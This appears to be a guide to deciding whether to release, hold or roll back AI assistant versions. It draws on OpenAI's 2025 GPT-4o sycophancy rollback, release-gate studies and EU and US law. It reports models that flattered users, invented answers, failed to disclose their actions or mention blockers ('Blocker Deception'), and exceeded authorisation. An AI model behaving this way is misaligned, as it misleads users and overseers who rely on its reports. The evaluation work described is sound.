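When a new version of an assistant is ready, the company has to decide whether to release or hold it. If a released version is faulty, the company can roll back to the previous one or repair the new one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it should have held, then withdrew it within days and published an unusually detailed account of what happened.

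### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

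Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some staff who tried it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive trial, and later called this "the wrong call".

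| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes from early usage and feedback that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

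At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, so a bad result might not have stopped the update either. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to manual testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

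A scorecard can't flag a behaviour it doesn't measure. Stricter limits on the existing tests would not have helped OpenAI, because the results were good. The testers' unease was the only warning before launch, and a company should treat such a warning as a reason to write a new test. OpenAI had a similar gap a few months later, when it launched the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 before it had created its tests for emotional reliance and mental health. When OpenAI later ran those tests, the model did badly on both, and only 50.7% of its responses on emotional reliance were acceptable.

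A monthly report is also too slow to be the only check on a model. If OpenAI had waited for a report at the end of April, the sycophantic version would have been in use for six days, and an update released on 2 April would have been in use for four weeks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company should run its full test set on every new version before release, and replay recent conversations if it can. After release, it should grade a small production sample every day.

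### What to do after a red or amber flag

The team should start the following procedure the same day for a red flag, but can work to the date in the action column for an amber flag.

1. Rerun the test on the same version, to rule out server errors and an unlucky run. The team should decide beforehand how many reruns it will do and average all the results, because otherwise it could keep going until it got a green one.
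2. Check the judge and the settings. This means rescoring the anchor set, comparing the measurement log with last month's, and having a person read some of the failures.
3. Find the affected topics by sorting the newly wrong answers by subject, language, product feature and length.
4. Contain the fault, for instance by sending the affected questions to staff or switching off a feature.
5. Repair the cause.
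6. Verify the repair on questions that nobody used while working on it, with the faulty and repaired versions side by side.
7. Watch the companion metrics, such as the refusal share for a repair meant to reduce wrong answers, for at least one more month.

Teams should contain a fault before finding its cause if it could seriously hurt someone. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt and began rolling the model back before it fully understood the cause.

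Steps 2 and 3 can change the diagnosis. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes several bad scores for GPT-5.2 that looked different after reviewers examined the failures. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. Some of the errors came from the grader, while the rest appeared to be a real decline on requests for help with illicit activities. On a test with images related to self-harm, reviewers found false alarms by the grader and concluded that the model met the launch requirements.

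In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers more often than earlier models did, partly because some prompts had strict instructions such as "Only output an integer". Those answers can still mislead users, but the finding suggests a different repair. A developer can change the prompt to let the model report a missing image.

In the running example, November's row is amber and marked "worse". Suppose the team finds nothing unusual in the rerun or the judge check, and sorts the changed answers by topic.

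| Topic | Questions | Newly wrong | No longer wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product specifications | 400 | 22 | 21 | +1 |
| Delivery and returns | 250 | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| Warranty | 150 | 31 | 5 | +26 |
| Other | 200 | 10 | 9 | +1 |

Warranty questions account for 26 of the 30 additional wrong answers. On that topic, 31 answers became wrong and 5 stopped being wrong, a split far too uneven to be chance, even allowing for the team having picked out the worst of four topics. In October, the assistant had declined 27 of the 31 questions it now gets wrong. According to the log, someone added a line to the system prompt in early November telling the assistant to give customers a direct answer about their cover. The team can send warranty questions to staff for a few days while it removes the line and reruns the test.

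To verify the repair, the team writes 150 new warranty questions and runs them on both versions. If about a quarter of the labels change, as they did between October and November, a test of that size can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, which is enough here because the warranty error rate rose by 17 points. The refusal share will probably rise again, and the team should check that the assistant isn't also declining warranty questions it used to answer correctly.

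### Prompt change, rollback, retrieval fix or retraining

The right repair depends on the cause and on how quickly the company needs it. The times below are rough guides for a company that already has working tests.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Hours | Every conversation that uses that system prompt | Can change unrelated behaviour, and may only partly suppress the fault |
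| Rollback | About a day | Every behaviour that the update changed | Removes the update's improvements along with its faults |
| Retrieval fix | Hours for one document, weeks for the search system | Only answers that draw on the documents | Few for one document, but a new search method can make other answers worse |
| Retraining | Weeks or longer | Potentially everything the model does | Can cause new faults anywhere, so it needs a full set of tests |

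OpenAI used the two fastest general remedies, first a prompt change and then a rollback. It describes the prompt change as a way to reduce much of the harm quickly while it prepared the rollback. This order is sensible whenever the old version is still available, because a prompt change is easy to undo.

A prompt is less dependable as a permanent repair because it can have side effects. Shapira and colleagues found that warning models against deferring to users also made them less likely to accept reliable information.

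Rollback is the safest choice when nobody knows the cause of a problem, since the company already has test results for the old version. It works only if the old version is still available. A company that uses another firm's model depends on the provider for this, and should check the old snapshot's retirement date before every upgrade. Rolling back also requires restoring the old system prompt and tool settings, because the old model may behave differently with the new ones.

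Retrieval fixes work for faithfulness errors that come from missing or outdated documents. If the assistant quotes last year's warranty terms from an old help page, replacing the page fixes the error without changing the model. Retrieval fixes won't help if the assistant had the right page and added something that isn't on it.

Of the four remedies, only retraining changes the model's underlying tendencies. The company should treat a retrained model as a new release and run a full scorecard on it.

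### A release gate in a small study

A release gate is an automatic check that a new version must pass before the company deploys it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant that had not yet reached outside customers. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times, usually with 59 to 133 test questions.

| Measure | Needed to promote | Range over 38 runs |
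|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept across a research conversation | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers met | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with the required evidence | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

The gate promoted a version if it met all five thresholds, rolled it back if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, and held it for smaller misses. It promoted 36 versions, held none and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both versions.

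The study gives a useful example of a fault that only one row detected, but it can't show how reliable the gate is. The two rejected runs were consecutive and had the same fault. The gate never issued a hold, so that part of the rule went untested. Maiorano counted a failure as severe if the gate's own rule called for a rollback, so the study can't show how many severe faults the gate missed. Even if independent reviewers had cleared all 36 promoted versions and the runs had been independent of each other, the true share of bad versions among those the gate promotes could still have been about 8%.

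Human reviewers also often disagreed with the gate on individual answers. Two people judged 60 cases without seeing its verdicts and agreed with them 67% and 63% of the time, little or no better than chance given how often each verdict occurred. This was partly because 16 of the 20 cases that the gate failed had no fault except slowness, which reviewers can't see in the text. But a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate passed, for faults such as invented product features. The evidence measure checks whether an answer cites something, so an answer that misstates its source can still satisfy it.

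A team that copies this design should change the rollback rule. With a safety threshold of 95%, a rollback limit set at 70% of the threshold is 66.5%, so a version that failed a third of its safety tests would only be held. Setting the limit as a failure rate avoids this. For example, the team could hold a version that fails more than 5% of its safety tests and reject one that fails more than 10%.

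The published pseudocode also treats a lower number as worse for every measure, including response time. As printed, it would roll back any version that answered in under 10.5 seconds and would have promoted none of the 38, so the real gate must have worked differently. Before relying on a gate, a team should test it on invented results to check that its decisions are correct.

### Three releases with mixed results

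Most updates improve some rows and worsen others. OpenAI's GPT-5 update of October 2025 greatly improved responses to people in distress, as described earlier, while the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA went from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI published those two figures without error bars or comment. With about 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.49 × 0.51/4,000 + 0.52 × 0.48/4,000) = 1.1 points

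The 95% interval for the rise is 0.8 to 5.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Rounding weakens this a little, because the actual rise could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and 2 points would not be significant in this calculation. But both versions presumably answered the same questions, and in a paired comparison even 2 points would be significant if fewer than about 40% of the labels changed. The rise is therefore probably real, at least on this test.

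The fall in accuracy from 0.46 to 0.44 is less certain because its interval, −4.2 to +0.2 points, includes zero. The rounded figures imply that refusals fell from about 5% to 4%, so answering more questions probably explains only part of the increase in errors.

Releasing the update still seems right. SimpleQA's questions are unusually obscure, and ChatGPT users have web search. Holding the update would have left people in distress with a version that responded acceptably to only about a quarter of the difficult mental health messages. But the improvement in mental health responses doesn't cancel out the additional wrong answers, so the SimpleQA row on a scorecard should have been marked "worse" and given an owner and a date for finding the cause.

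In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, although the model had improved in some respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on communicating what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. By then, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it.

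This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI, as the company promised after the GPT-4o incident. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy or factual errors could block one, because the concern was mainly about a model that takes actions on a user's behalf.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, again with mixed results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported better results on demanding tasks. On most alignment tests, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to passages from the system card quoted by thezvi. However, Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file they were supposed to edit. OpenAI added instructions to its coding tool Codex that reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*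 (2026) covers the problem on a separate page headed "Blocker Deception".

An omission of this kind can be worse for the user than an open failure, because someone who receives a finished presentation has no reason to check whether the model found the sales figures. The new instructions are a prompt change, so they protect people only where OpenAI has added them. A company that builds on the same models with its own system prompt should write similar instructions and test them, for example with 200 tasks that each lack a necessary file. It should also run tasks with nothing missing, to check whether the assistant starts to report obstacles that don't exist.

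The passages thezvi quotes describe another repair. After finding that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. Jain used words rather than numbers to describe the bar that GPT-6.1 missed, so outsiders can't tell from her statement whether GPT-6.2's omissions fell below the same bar. Written limits would make such decisions easier to compare, both inside and outside a company.

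### When a metric should block a release

Before it sees any results, the company should decide what each flag means for a release. The following defaults would suit many companies.

| Result for the new version | Default | Acceptable reason for an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Red on a behaviour that can seriously hurt people | Hold | People have read the failures and found that the judge was wrong |
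| Red on any other row | Hold | The version now in use does more serious harm, or the company can switch off the affected feature |
| Amber and significantly worse | Release, with an owner and a date | Testers have noticed the same fault and think it is serious |
| Grey | Hold until the team has a valid measurement | None for serious harm; for other rows, people have graded a sample by hand |
| All green, but testers are uneasy | Hold for a few days and write a test for what worries them | The testers have read more answers and withdrawn the objection |

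The argument for a binding block is that companies face pressure to launch. By the time the results arrive, the company may have announced a date, and the people making the decision have spent months on the update. They can nearly always find a favourable number to cite, such as the trial ratings for GPT-4o, but a limit the company set in advance is harder to argue away.

Blocking releases automatically also leads to mistakes. A strict gate would have held GPT-5.2 because of a grader's false alarms. If a company blocked every version that scored significantly worse on any of 12 independent rows, testing each row at the usual 5% level, it would hold about 26% of harmless updates. Such a rule would also have stopped GPT-5's October update. Holding an update also leaves the current version, with its own faults, in use.

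People should therefore have more freedom to use their judgement to stop a release than to force one through. A wrongful hold usually delays a release by days or weeks, while a wrongful release can reach every user before anyone notices. Testers who want a hold need only describe what bothers them, but anyone who wants to release a version despite a red flag should have to show that one of the listed exceptions applies.

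This asymmetry could let cautious staff delay useful improvements indefinitely, so a time limit helps. If nobody has turned a vague objection into examples or a test within, say, five working days, the person with final authority decides. An urgent security or safety repair may justify a shorter limit.

Each exception needs a written record with the flag, the reason, the name of the person who approved it, and an expiry date. If the fault remains after 30 days, somebody has to approve the exception again or withdraw the version. The company should review these records once a year. If it overrode five of its last six red flags, either the limits are too strict or people have stopped taking them seriously.

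### Who should decide

The person who can release a version despite a red flag should not be the row's owner or the manager responsible for the launch, because both have a stake in the decision. In a large company, this person could be a head of safety or quality who reports to the chief executive separately from the product team. In a small one, it could be the head of customer support, who deals with the consequences of a bad release. The chief executive can keep the right to overrule that person, but should put any such decision in writing.

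Stopping a faulty version should require less seniority than releasing one. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night, when a committee would have been hard to assemble. The on-call employee should be able to switch off a feature or restore the previous version without asking permission, and should have practised doing both. Bringing the withdrawn version back is a new release, so the release authority should decide whether to do it.

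A company that uses another firm's model can hold its own upgrade, change its prompt or switch to another provider, but it can't make the provider restore an old model. Its contract should specify how much notice the provider must give before changing or retiring a version.

### What the law requires after release

The EU AI Act has the most detailed general rules on monitoring after release, which vary with how a company uses a system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and marking exams. Providers of systems for these uses must have a plan for monitoring performance throughout each system's life. They must correct, withdraw, disable or recall any system that doesn't comply with the Act.

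They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days and within 10 if someone has died. Companies that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Under the original Act, most of the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of them until as late as December 2027, so a company should check which date now applies to its product.

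An ordinary customer-service assistant is usually not high-risk, and its operator mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, in force since August 2025, to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. A rise in the wrong-answer share from 25% to 28% would not count by itself, but a wrong answer about a medicine might if it led to someone being hospitalised.

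The Act doesn't require a monthly scorecard, set a maximum hallucination rate, include a specific test for sycophancy or oblige a company to roll back a model when a metric turns red. A scorecard can supply evidence for a high-risk system's monitoring plan, but the plan also has to cover matters this kind of scorecard leaves out.

In the United States, no general federal law requires companies to monitor a chatbot's truthfulness after release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents involve catastrophic risks, such as injury or death caused by loss of control over a model, rather than everyday errors.

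A company can be liable for what its assistant tells people. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It can make a manufacturer liable for injuries and certain other damage caused by a defect, including one that a later update introduced. In a dispute, a signed exception could show that a company knew about a fault when it released the model. This is a reason to write exceptions carefully and have a lawyer review the serious ones, but not a reason to stop recording them.
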